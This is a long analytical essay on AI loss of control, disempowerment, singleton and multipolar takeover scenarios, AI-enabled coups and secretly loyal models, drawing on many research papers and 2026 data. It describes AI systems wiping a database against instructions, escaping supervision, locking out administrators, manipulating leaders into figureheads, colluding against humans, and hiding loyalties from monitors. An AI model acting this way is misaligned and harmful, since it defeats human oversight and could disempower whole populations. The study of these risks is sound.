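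Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. In one of Bales's examples, humans keep most of Earth's resources and flourish there, while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build a civilisation in which humans have no say.

Bales shows that AI systems can become powerful without taking power from humanity, because power to do things is different from power over others. Domination always has a victim, but a researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and leaves other people able to do more as well. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power is that power helps with almost any goal, and this concerns power to do things. To conclude that AI systems will disempower humans, one needs a further premise, for example that the systems will compete with people for scarce resources, or that they will find force more effective than trade.

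The three forms also have different causes. AI systems strong enough to overpower people would have a reason to dominate them if the systems still needed human labour or feared human interference. Far more capable systems might have neither reason but could still incapacitate everyone by taking the resources. Bales thinks the case for the most radical outcomes is speculative, because it depends on AI systems having goals so vast that no amount of resources would satisfy them.

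### How much control, and for how long

Loss of control also comes in degrees. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, use two axes in their *Loss of Control Playbook*. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the harm from continuing. They distinguish three degrees:

- Deviation: the harm is limited and easy to contain. In a real case, an AI coding system wiped a database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. Stix and colleagues do not count such events as loss of control.
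- Bounded loss of control: the damage is great, and people can contain it, though perhaps at enormous cost. In one scenario an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl until people manage to take the systems offline.
- Strict loss of control: the harm is maximal and permanent, as in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. Eight of these were bounded and four were strict, and the four strict ones were all extinctions. They set the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion in damage, adapting a threshold that the US government used to identify national-level events. The AI agents' attack on Hugging Face would therefore count as a deviation if it caused less damage than that,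 however far the agents had escaped supervision.

A bigger problem is that they used the same economic estimate for severity and for persistence. Every scenario therefore lies on the diagonal of their graph, which cannot show a mild but permanent loss. They grant that severity and persistence are not always equivalent, and they leave human disempowerment out of the study because it is very uncertain. But gradual disempowerment might cause a mild, permanent loss, at least in its early stages. A society that grew rich under permanent AI rule might show no economic damage.

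Official definitions also differ on whether a loss of control must last. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, people lose control when they can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Stix and colleagues observe that the wiped database could fit the European definition, read broadly, but doesn't fit the report's.

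### Human-machine systems

All these definitions are easiest to apply when people are on one side and AI systems on the other. In practice, people and AI systems will usually be mixed. A human-machine system, such as a company or state that relies on AI, consists of people and AI systems working together towards one goal.

When humans and AI systems work together, the humans can have very different amounts of control. Chin and colleagues describe a study by Randazzo and co-authors (2025), which found that management consultants worked with generative AI in three ways. Some used it at every stage, questioning and checking what it produced. Others gave it selected subtasks and kept the judgement for themselves. A third group handed over both the analysis and the evaluation, and produced fast but shallow work.

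Formal control is the authority to decide, while effective control is the power to determine what actually happens. The same party often has both, but people can have formal control without effective control when they have too little time, knowledge or interest to check what an AI system gives them.

In May 2026, for example, Starbucks Korea launched a "Tank Day" promotion for a tumbler on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many people took as mockery of the country's democracy movement. The company's investigation traced the slogan to a generative AI tool. Seven people had reportedly taken part in a four-stage approval process, and some had signed without opening the attachments. Someone reportedly added the slogan later without sending it up for approval. The managers had formal control, but neither they nor the AI tool seem to have had effective control of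 the result. It would be odd to say that the tool had it, since nothing suggests that it was aiming for a scandal.

An AI system can also hold a formal office without real power. Albania has appointed a chatbot named Diella as a minister, and Chin and colleagues describe it as having taken over decisions "at least on paper". Whoever writes Diella's instructions may have more influence than Diella does. Arbel and co-authors propose companies with the opposite arrangement, in which people would have formal control as owners and AI systems would run the business.

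### A leader who signs everything

Suppose a president signs all 500 recommendations that an AI adviser makes in a year. The president chose the adviser's aims, which are peace and low unemployment, and can dismiss it at any time, but no longer reads its reasoning. The country is doing well. This case is plausible given that an American general, William Taylor, said in 2025 that he consulted ChatGPT on decisions that affected thousands of soldiers, though consulting an AI is very different from approving everything it recommends.

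| Definition | Has control passed to the AI adviser? |
| --- | --- |
| Chin and colleagues | No for the broad aims, if the adviser serves them; yes for the choice of policies |
| Bales, domination | Arguable: the adviser could get almost anything signed, but the president consents |
| Bales, incapacitation | No: people can still build good lives |
| Bales, disenfranchisement | Yes within this country, as far as the adviser's choices shape its future |
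| EU code of practice | No: the president can still shut the adviser down |
| International AI Safety Report | No: there is a clear path to regaining control |
| Stix and colleagues | No: there is no damage to measure |

This country is human-led by the two official definitions but close to AI-led by the standard of disenfranchisement. The classifications differ because the president still has the authority to decide but no longer uses it.

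If the adviser also begins to propose the aims, and the president signs those too, the president has lost control even in Chin and colleagues' sense. They warn that deference is most dangerous here, because a bad strategic goal can go undetected for years, while a bad operational one is soon noticed. Bales does not call it disenfranchisement if the adviser instead wins the signatures by changing what the president believes and wants, but thinks this raises similar issues.

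Dependence is harder to classify. After ten years the ministries may employ nobody who can do the adviser's work. The president could still switch the adviser off, but the government would stop functioning. Chin and colleagues cite trials in which people worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant and then unexpectedly lost it. They solved 57% of the problems after that, compared with 73% for people who had never had an assistant. Governing is different from solving fraction problems, but the result suggests that people can lose the ability to take back a task while keeping the right to do so. If we define control as having an off switch, we overlook this loss and how it can turn rulers into figureheads.

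The record of 500 signatures is poor evidence of whether the president is in control. A president who studied every recommendation and found all of them excellent would leave the same record as one who would sign anything. The two would respond differently to a bad recommendation. Officials could test this by secretly adding a few recommendations that conflict with the president's stated aims and counting how many the president rejects. A president who rejects none might still get good results from a loyal adviser, but could not tell whether the adviser was still loyal.

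### Counting humans and AI systems together

The president's case has one person and one AI system, but most real cases have more of both. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) count both the humans and the AI systems, always giving the number of humans first. They treat the relationship as delegation, in which humans hand tasks to AI systems.

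| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One human stakeholder | Single/single: a president with one adviser | Single/multi: a junta with separate systems for weapons, logistics and surveillance |
| Several human stakeholders | Multi/single: governments that share one system | Multi/multi: competing companies, each with its own AI managers |

A single stakeholder may be a person or an institution, if the institution is united enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. Critch and Krueger leave open how united it must be. A junta of five generals, for example, might count as a single stakeholder during a coup but not a week later, if the generals disagree about how to govern.

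Critch and Krueger expect single/single cases not to last. Outsiders will want a share in any powerful system, and its creators may disagree about how to use it, so the number of stakeholders grows. The creators can also earn money by selling copies, and other groups will try to reproduce what the system can do, so the number of systems grows too. Critch and Krueger call this the multiplicity thesis. If it is right, a method that makes one AI system obey one person solves only the first part of the problem. People might manage the rest by ordinary cooperation, as when governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Critch and Krueger contrast this with the "flash crash" of 2010, in which competing trading programs interacted and caused the stock market to collapse briefly.

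The scheme describes who delegates to whom but does not show who ends up in control. Critch and Krueger deliberately treat humans as the ones who act, so an AI system that has overthrown its users has no obvious place among the four types. They cover that danger with a separate concept, "prepotent" AI, meaning AI that transforms the world at least as much as humanity has and that humans could not stop even if they all suddenly agreed to.

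The unanimity condition is demanding. In an economy of competing AI-run firms that people could shut down only if everyone acted together, the AI is not prepotent, because humanity could still stop it. But eight billion people will not suddenly agree to do so, so humanity has little control in practice.

### Which humans, and whether control is good

Sorting the world into human control and AI control can hide the more important question of which humans are in control, since a democracy and a junta both count as human-led. Bales's concept of disenfranchisement has the same limitation. It covers humanity's loss of influence whether the decisions would otherwise have been made through democratic consultation or on one dictator's whims, though Bales acknowledges in a note that a cruel dictator's loss of control is a different matter from a democracy's.

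Classifying control as either human or AI can also lead investigators to blame the wrong party. Suppose the company that built the president's AI adviser has secretly retrained it to favour the company's interests. A few people at the company now control the country, though from outside the AI seems to. Investigators who concluded that the AI was in charge would look for a flaw in its alignment, when it is doing exactly what its makers want. A typology therefore needs to cover which people hold effective control, as well as whether people do.

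Control is not always good. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whose argument Chin and colleagues discuss, points out that self-control is usually good but control over other people often is not, with slavery as the clearest case. Some forms of control over AI systems might be objectionable too. The philosopher Vacek replied that limited but considerable control over AI is still desirable. Chin and colleagues define control without regard to whether a goal is worth achieving, so by their definition generals who use obedient AI systems to hold a country down have a great deal of control. Bales raises the possibility that if AI systems had moral status and greatly outnumbered people, it might be just for them to have more influence than people do. But Bales adds that this would not make it desirable to create such a society.

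## The two questions combined into four cells

Classifying outcomes by how many powers there are and whether humans or AI systems control them gives four combinations, which two forum posts arrange in a grid. *Paths to failure* (O'Connell, Ishan, von Wendt and colleagues, 2023) reports a group's discussions at AI Safety Camp, an online research programme, and describes its map as preliminary and very likely incomplete. A single author presented the Cadca Transition Map in a first post on LessWrong. Both posts try to explain how the world might move from one cell to another, but their arguments are informal and use no data set or formal model.

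| | Many powers | One power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI systems in control | Many AI powers: AI systems with different goals make the important decisions (Cadca: "artificial agora") | One AI power: a single AI system, or several with one goal, dominates the world (Cadca: "supersovereign") |
| Humans in control | Many human-led powers: states and companies compete and use AI, as they do now (Cadca: "fragmented nation-states") | One human-led power: a state or company rules the world with the help of AI (Cadca: "panoptic state") |

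### What each grid assumes

O'Connell and colleagues distinguish autonomous AI from human-machine systems, and unipolar from multipolar scenarios. They count AI systems by their goals, so copies and subordinate programs with the same goal count as one AI. But they count companies and states when humans are in control. Because the unit changes between the two rows, the number of powers can fall without any conquest.

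They also make four assumptions about AI:

- A sufficiently advanced AI system will be able to defeat every human attempt to correct or stop it.
- It need not be superintelligent, or even good at most tasks, to do this. Skill at hacking or at manipulating people might be enough.
- Such a system will arrive before anyone knows how to give it a provably beneficial goal, so it will be misaligned by default.
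- Far more of the goals it could have would ruin what people value than would preserve it, so the probability of an existential catastrophe is significant.

The argument about the grid starts from these assumptions, which already imply that control by AI is dangerous. The group traces each path only to the point where people can no longer stop the AI, so it does not describe what a world under one AI power would be like. Its claim about how such a world would end comes from the fourth assumption.

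The Cadca map starts from the opposite assumption, that AI is perfectly obedient, and considers whether competition over its use could still lead to catastrophe. Its axes are continuous. Centralisation is how far the number of sovereign actors has fallen towards one, and integration is how much say AI has in governing. Two blocs that dominate all other countries would fall in the "panoptic state", just inside its border with the present.

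The border between human and AI control is harder to find. In the most automated version of the panoptic state, AI runs policing, taxation and economic planning while a human elite makes the high-level decisions. This is almost the same as the least automated version of the supersovereign cell, where AI manages most of government while a few people set the agenda. O'Connell and colleagues would classify both as one human-led power, provided the people at the top still had real influence over decisions.

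The assumption of obedience also no longer seems to hold at the top of the Cadca map, where AI systems compete in pursuit of their own goals and humans hardly matter. Perfectly obedient systems would pursue their owners' goals instead. The most charitable reading is that the owners have told their systems to act on their own judgement, because any owner who stops to check loses to a faster competitor. That would be a failure of delegation, which better alignment might not prevent.

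Both posts conclude that the world is heading for one AI power. They start from opposite assumptions, which would normally make their agreement good evidence, but it is weaker here because the Cadca argument drops its assumption before reaching the conclusion. The outcomes also differ, since for O'Connell's group the single AI is misaligned and probably fatal, while the supersovereign in the Cadca argument could just as well build a utopia.

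### Why three of the cells might be unstable

O'Connell and colleagues call their central claim the "singleton attractor hypothesis". It states that all AI systems will eventually converge on a single utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome, however many powers there were at the start and however humans and AI divided control. An attractor is a state that a system moves towards from many different starting points. The argument has six steps:

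1. Competition pushes companies and states to build more capable AI and to give it more control.
2. If several of them succeed at about the same time, they fight over computing power, money and military strength.
3. Each AI system can improve its own intelligence, with or without human help, but they improve at different speeds. The fastest improver pulls away from the rest.
4. It can acquire any skill its rivals have, so it gains nothing by cooperating with them, and it destroys them or takes them over.
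5. If the winner is a human-machine system, the people in it rely more and more on the AI's decisions, either willingly or because the AI manipulates or forces them. In the end they are figureheads.
6. One AI system remains in control, and by assumption it is misaligned.

Steps 2 to 4 reduce the number of powers, and step 5 replaces human control with AI control. The group calls step 5 "takeover from within". A commenter on *Paths to failure* added that it would probably be quite easy to train an AI system to predict what an organisation's human members would do. If a company's AI correctly predicted the chief executive's decisions, the company could save time by acting on the predictions, and eventually nobody might notice whether the chief executive was still making decisions.

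The group also appeals to history, pointing out that our ancestors exterminated the other human species, along with many other mammals, and reshaped the Earth to suit themselves. This is some evidence that more intelligent beings displace less intelligent ones, but it is poor evidence that a single goal wins, because *Homo sapiens* has never had a single goal, which makes human dominance a multipolar outcome by the group's own way of counting.

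The Cadca map reaches the same cell by adding up forces, which its author calls vectors.

| Force | Direction on the map | How it works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Centralisation | Fewer powers, slightly more AI control | Strong states absorb weak ones, and those with the most computing power train the best AI |
| Automation | More AI control, slightly fewer powers | States that adopt AI sooner become richer and stronger than the rest |
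| Public reluctance | More human control | People fear for their jobs and distrust AI, and a disaster could make this much stronger |
| Political inertia | More powers, slightly more human control | Governments change slowly and dislike giving up power to larger coalitions |
| Proliferation | More powers, more AI control | Open models let more organisations and individuals use powerful AI; antitrust action against large companies could have a similar effect |

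The author judges that centralisation and automation are stronger than the forces against them but does not estimate the strength of any of the five forces. The main evidence is that perhaps ten thousand tribes have merged into about 195 countries. But the number of countries has risen over the last eighty years, mainly because empires broke up. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now. Most of the new states are small, so power may have spread less than sovereignty has, but the trend towards centralisation is still much less regular than it would have to be to support the argument.

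The two posts also disagree about how long a single human-led power would last. O'Connell's group thinks it would soon give way to its own AI. The Cadca author calls the panoptic state inherently stable, because its rulers could use AI to control or even overwrite public opposition, and expects only a slow pressure for efficiency to undo it. If such a regime lasted for centuries before its AI took over, it would be more than a transitional stage. The Cadca author also thinks people can influence the route to a supersovereign, and that the route matters. A supersovereign that grew out of a panoptic state would probably be authoritarian, while one that emerged from many AI powers would have had to destroy its rivals.

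Both posts allow for paths that don't end with one AI power. The Cadca post includes a "flashout", in which civilisation collapses, for example through nuclear war. O'Connell and colleagues describe a war between AI systems that wrecks the infrastructure everyone depends on, and accidents in which a controllable AI does the same. Such a collapse might leave no powers at all, an outcome for which the grid has no cell.

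### Would the fastest improver defeat everyone else?

The claim in step 4 that a superior system has nothing to gain from weaker ones conflicts with a basic result in economics. Suppose that in one day system A can design ten chips or repair ten machines, while system B can design one chip or repair four machines. For each machine it repairs, A gives up one chip design, while B gives up only a quarter of one. If A gives B half a design for each repair, both gain, even though A is better at both tasks. Economists call this comparative advantage.

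O'Connell's group argues that cooperation lasts only while each side keeps some advantage, and that an AI which can improve without limit will acquire every skill. That does not answer the objection, because B in the example has no such advantage and trade is still worthwhile. A better reply is that A could seize B's computers and run its own software on them. The same machines would then produce ten designs or ten repairs a day. Human conquerors could never put their own minds into the people they conquered, so they had more reason to let those people keep working and tax them. Gains from trade therefore protect a weaker AI only if taking its resources is difficult or risky.

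The weaker systems could threaten the leader by joining forces. Suppose five systems start out equal, and the leader's capability doubles every three months while each of the others doubles every four. After two years the leader is 256 times as capable as it was, and each rival is 64 times as capable. If capabilities simply add up, the four rivals together match the leader at that point and then fall behind. Eight rivals would stay ahead of the leader for three years. If the difference in speed lasts, a coalition only delays being overtaken, but it has two or three years to attack the leader or force it to accept terms.

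The result changes if followers can copy. Suppose each rival stays four months behind a leader whose capability doubles every three months. The leader is then always about 2.5 times as capable as any one rival, but four rivals together are about 1.6 times as capable as the leader. So the argument depends heavily on whether the leader's lead, measured in months, grows or stays the same. O'Connell's group assumes that it grows, because it pictures each AI improving itself in isolation. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) makes a related criticism of AI researchers, who mostly imagine the future of AI as a single superintelligent agent.

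People might try to keep the balance themselves by playing AI systems off against one another. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) mentions this strategy but warns that such interactions are difficult to formalise and that the AI systems might collude against humans. It also cites an argument by Salib and Goldstein that several actors in this position face a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the others do, each actor does better by attacking, although all would be better off if nobody attacked. The usual result is conflict, unless they have a strong way to cooperate or trust one another.

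An enforceable agreement would deter attacks by making an attacker lose more than it gained. In principle, AI systems could enforce agreements better than states do, for example by inspecting one another's code or jointly building a system to carry out the terms. At present, inspection would not help much because nobody can reliably read a system's goals from its internal workings.

O'Connell and colleagues consider a version of this in which rivals merge their goals. For example, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips and an AI that values cats might combine into one that makes cat-shaped paperclips. They think domination is more likely, because a bargain reflects the parties' strengths when they make it, and these rivals' strengths keep changing. This is a good reason to doubt that agreements would last. But a merger would also leave only one goal, so it would confirm the singleton attractor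 hypothesis as they word it. Agreements could therefore prevent a conquest and still leave the world with one power. That power might be human-led if states merged by treaty before handing control to AI.

The last doubt about step 4 is whether the leader can attack before the other side's defence is ready. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, the leader wins only if it can, and greater intelligence does not guarantee that. Recent evidence from computer security shows that attacks can be ready before defences. The research institute Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose parameters anyone can download. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Publishing a fix can thus show attackers where the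 flaw is. However, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities, so weaker parties can also mount such attacks, and a leader would have to defend itself against all of them.

### From doing more work to making the decisions

Step 5 requires people to give up decisions as well as work. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) describes how this could happen without any malice by the AI. Institutions send more and more important decisions to whichever part of the organisation handles them most efficiently, until authority is concentrated there. The paper proposes that people keep control of irreversible decisions, critical resources and any expansion of the AI system. If they did, AI could do nearly all the work and the world would still be human-led.

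Competition is the usual reason to expect them to fail, since a company that waits for human approval loses to one that does not. But this reason disappears once a single power has defeated its rivals, because a world government can wait for approval without losing to anyone. Both posts explain why competing powers automate their decisions, then assume that the pressure to automate continues after the competition is over. Something else would have to sustain it, which might be convenience, rivalry between officials, or manipulation by a misaligned AI. The group's own assumptions include the last of these, but the Cadca assumption of obedience rules it out.

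The rulers may also be harder to remove than past rulers. *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025) argues against the idea of a stable singleton because rigid control from the top nearly always creates pressure to redistribute power. That pressure has usually come from people the rulers needed. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, explain how AI could weaken it. Loyal AI systems could replace the generals and senior officials who might otherwise organise a coup. Ordinary people could lose the influence they have as workers, soldiers and customers. A growing lead in AI could keep foreign rivals from catching up, and values built into AI systems could outlast the leader.

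Some of these mechanisms would also make takeover from within easier. A ruler who has replaced every general with AI has no human general left to ask whether the AI is still loyal. If the AI keeps following the ruler's instructions for two hundred years after the ruler dies, it is unclear whether humans are in control.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives a different reason to doubt that a state which wins the AI race would be stable. An engineer or a hacker could plant a backdoor in its most powerful AI system and use it for a "snap coup". The coup would replace the state's rulers, but the world would still have one human-led power, so it would stay in the same cell.

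Public resistance could interrupt the process earlier, while there are still many powers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that AI futures depend on how societies react, because awareness that people could permanently lose control already affects public feeling and may in turn influence decisions. According to the paper, this makes a smooth slide into disempowerment less likely, though it does not rule out takeover attempts that ignore public debate. On the Cadca map, this reaction would strengthen public reluctance, the only force that points directly towards human control.

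### Where the world stands in 2026

Both posts describe the present as a world of many human-led powers, and the figures for 2026 support this, though the number of powers varies considerably with the measure used.

AI computing power is very concentrated among states. About 72% of the computing power acquired worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is widening. The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, puts the American share of new computing power in the first half of 2026 at 78%. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but many are weaker models. Epoch AI expects China's Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power in 2026 as America's Nvidia.

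Companies are more evenly matched. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading American developers used at the end of 2025, measured in the equivalent of Nvidia's H100 chips:

| Developer | Median estimate, H100 equivalents |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 |
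| SpaceXAI | 615,000 |

OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is well within the margin of error, and the other four developers together had about 2.5 times as much computing power as OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power and that all five developers together probably used less than half. On these numbers, a coalition could easily balance OpenAI, at least in hardware.

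Fewer companies own the hardware. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Further up the supply chain, Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, according to Stead and Hobbs, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors. A supplier that could refuse to deliver would have considerable power over everyone else. But TSMC does not run the most capable AI systems, and governments can put pressure on it, so this kind of concentration is still far from a singleton.

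Capability spreads faster than hardware. Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. In October 2025 it estimated the gap at around three months. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI estimates a gap of six to seven months. A British government institute estimates four to seven, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

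This is the best available evidence against step 3, because the fastest improvers have not pulled away so far. But the comparison covers only models that companies have released. A leader could keep its best system for itself, which would also make that system harder to copy. A four-month lag also becomes a larger gap in capability as progress speeds up, even if the lag itself never grows.

Most of the evidence on who is in control comes from one laboratory, OpenAI. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reported that the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. Before June, the agents' total running time had been lower than the researchers' working time. A November follow-up with the same main title gave figures on how often agents finish research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds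 Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the share rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

AI is doing much more of the work, but the case that it makes the decisions is weak. OpenAI states that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system. Very little of the text its agents produced was high-level planning. That measure probably understates the agents' influence, because one sentence can redirect a month of work. A better measure would be how often researchers reject an agent's advice about what to do next, but the report does not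 include that figure.

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in is stronger evidence that people are in charge. On July 20 it shut down the service it used for training, and it paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. In August it restricted its Astra model after finding signs of dangerous hacking ability. In the training OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by a further 59% in a week. People could stop a particular system, but they were still under pressure to use the hardware, and work on other models made up for about 85% of the drop.

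There are also small signs of the dependence that step 5 requires. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team has stopped holding the sessions. Its members now work on other improvements. They could presumably resume the sessions if the agents became unavailable, but that gets harder the longer nobody practises troubleshooting.

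## Catastrophes in which one group or one AI system holds power

A small group using AI to seize power would use much the same methods as an AI system seizing power for itself. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to overthrow a government. Davidson compares this threat, step by step, with AI takeover, in which AI systems with goals undesirable to humans come to make the most important decisions.

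| Step | AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Humanity develops superhuman AI | Humanity develops superhuman AI |
| 2 | The AI is misaligned and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
| 3 | The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the group |

Whether a group uses an AI system to seize power or the system seizes power for itself, the AI has to plan, hack, persuade or fight better than whoever is defending the government. Evidence that AI is improving at these things is therefore a reason to think both outcomes are more likely. Evidence that AI systems obey the people directing them is a reason to think a takeover by a group is more likely and a takeover by an AI system is less likely.

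The two threats differ in scale, though. Davidson and his co-authors write mostly about seizing one country, whereas AI takeover usually means taking over the whole world. Davidson suggests that a person who wanted to rule the world might do best to start with a coup in the United States, or in whichever country leads in superhuman AI, and expand from there.

### Coups that need hardly anyone

Suppose a plot needs the cooperation of 20 commanders, and each has an 80% chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 cooperate is about 1%. If AI replaces 17 of them, the chance that the other three all cooperate is about 51%. Real officers do not decide independently, because each wants to end up on the winning side and watches what the others do, so plotters have often rushed to seize the radio station and announce that they have already won. A person with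 an army of machines that obey them would need to convince almost no one.

Davidson and colleagues think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the projects that build the best AI. A head of state could insist that military AI systems follow presidential orders over the law, and to keep up with a foreign army, the military could deploy those systems before adding safeguards. A head of state without military AI could still use loyal AI systems in government to watch opponents, censor them and choose whom to prosecute, until elections no longer mattered.

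A company executive has no army but might have sole access to the most capable AI. That AI could design autonomous weapons without human engineers who might alert the press, or take control of the military's existing drones and robots.

Davidson and colleagues note that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, so a plotter might not need to control a whole army. But those coups worked because the rest of the army did not intervene. If a country had automated a tenth of its forces, the people in the rest would still have to decide whether to resist. They would need to know what was happening and trust their communications, which a plotter with superhuman hacking ability would presumably attack first.

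### Loyalties that nobody can see

A plotter might not need to give AI systems suspicious orders if the systems were secretly loyal to the plotter from the start. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) calls a model secretly loyal if it advances the interests of a specific actor without its operators, auditors or users being told. The paper calls this actor the principal, who could be a foreign state or an executive at the company that built the model.

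Davidson and colleagues illustrate this kind of catastrophe with a story set in 2030. The US government puts all advanced AI development under one project, led by Nathan Reeves. He gradually replaces the project's researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and then orders them to make all future systems secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes the loyalty on to the next. Outside experts test the systems but don't detect the loyalty, and the army buys drones and tanks that run on them. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

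The evidence for such loyalties still falls far short of what this story describes. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary by Kwon and colleagues, distinguishes narrow loyalties, in which a set trigger produces a set action, from broad ones, in which the model looks for chances to help its principal in every situation and judges for itself how to take them. In 2026, Lamerton and Roger built narrow loyalties into open models, and auditors who could only question the models failed to distinguish them from ordinary ones. Reeves's plan needs something close to a broad loyalty, and it is an open question whether present methods can produce one.

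The clearest case of a widely used model favoring one person's views may have been an accident. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and arose from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, it does not fit the summary's definition of a secret loyalty, which requires intent, but it shows that a model can give one person's opinions special weight without anyone planning it.

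Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, gives three conditions for a secret loyalty to be dangerous: training has to produce the loyalty that its author intended, the AI has to hide it, and the AI has to be capable enough, and in the right places, to act on it. Banerjee thinks that the first condition already holds or nearly does, and that the third will hold once AI can train its own successors. The second is the least certain, because developers can read much of an AI system's written reasoning and close off its private channels, which nobody can do to a human spy. However, a superintelligent system might get around any monitoring.

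Banerjee argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment. One reason is that auditors know roughly whom to look for, perhaps 25 high-priority suspects and 500 to 2,000 company insiders. Another is that a plotter is unlikely to compromise the models at every company. If each of three companies had an independent 10% chance of having a compromised model, the chance that all three did would be 0.1%, so their models could check one another. This check would work less well against misalignment, because a flaw in the methods that all three companies use would affect all of their models.

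This seems right for a rogue engineer but less so for someone like Reeves. Banerjee expects a human attacker to give an AI researcher written instructions, which monitors could catch, but Reeves would control the monitors. Catching the culprit once and banning them from the industry also works better on employees than on the person who runs the project. And if one project is far ahead, which Banerjee thinks is more likely than not, there is no rival model to check against.

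### From a coup to extreme concentration

Stead and Hobbs proposed a definition in 2026 that shows how much more than a coup is necessary for permanent rule. Extreme AI-driven power concentration has three parts:

- Acquisition: AI enables one actor or a small group to gain great power, for example through sole access to the best models or chips, or by combining AI with an existing security service.
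- Disempowerment: the group uses this power to severely disempower a majority of people, whether politically, economically, by force or by controlling what they know.
- Entrenchment: the new order sustains itself, and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

Reeves has acquired power, and he may be hard to remove. But Stead and Hobbs are concerned with global disempowerment, and the United States has only about 4% of the world's people. His coup meets their definition only if his rule or its effects reach most of the other 96%.

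Hadshar similarly writes in *Extreme power concentration* that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, no company earns as much as 1%, and no single institution makes all the important decisions. A coup could therefore be a step towards extreme concentration, or the last step if power was already concentrated, but it would not be enough by itself.

Hadshar also describes two ways power could become concentrated without a coup. A country or company might grow so rich that it could buy or ignore everyone else, or people might lose the ability to see what was happening and organise against it. In Hadshar's illustration, a company called Apex holds three of nine seats on a council that controls American AI, and its systems write most of the proposals, evaluate them and advise the public. By 2035, its executives could seize power but do not need to.

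Even a fast-growing economy would take years to outgrow the rest of the world. In the Apex story, the American economy triples while other countries stagnate. If it started with a quarter of the world's output, it would then have half. To reach 99%, an economy that starts at a quarter and grows by 30% a year would need about 25 years if the rest of the world grew by 3% a year. If it doubled every year, it would need between eight and nine years. In either case, other countries could see this coming but might not be able to stop it.

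The sociologist Michael Mann's division of power into four sources helps explain why AI might concentrate all of it.

| Source of power | Whom the powerful depend on now | How AI could end the dependence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ideological | Teachers, journalists, clergy and others whom people trust | AI persuades people directly and selects what they see |
| Economic | Workers, who receive roughly 55% of GDP | AI does the work, and its owners receive the income |
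| Military | Soldiers, who may refuse orders | Drones and robots obey whoever commands them |
| Political | Officials, taxpayers and voters | AI runs the offices, and AI companies pay most of the taxes |

These sources are partly independent. A general can command a division and still lose an election, and a billionaire cannot order an arrest. This has limited how much power any one person could gain. AI weakens this limit because the same models could write propaganda, run factories, fly drones and process tax returns, so a large enough lead in AI would give its holder a lead in all four.

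States that live off oil are a well-known precedent for the economic argument. They need little from their citizens, and many treat them badly. A reader of Hadshar's notes, *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, replied that Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and did not become noticeably more authoritarian. The reader admitted that this was a single case and that oil makes up far less than 95% of Norway's economy. Norway also still needs its citizens to staff its hospitals, ministries and army. The case suggests that good institutions can survive oil wealth, but it can't show whether they would survive if the state no longer needed its people at all.

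### One AI system pulls ahead

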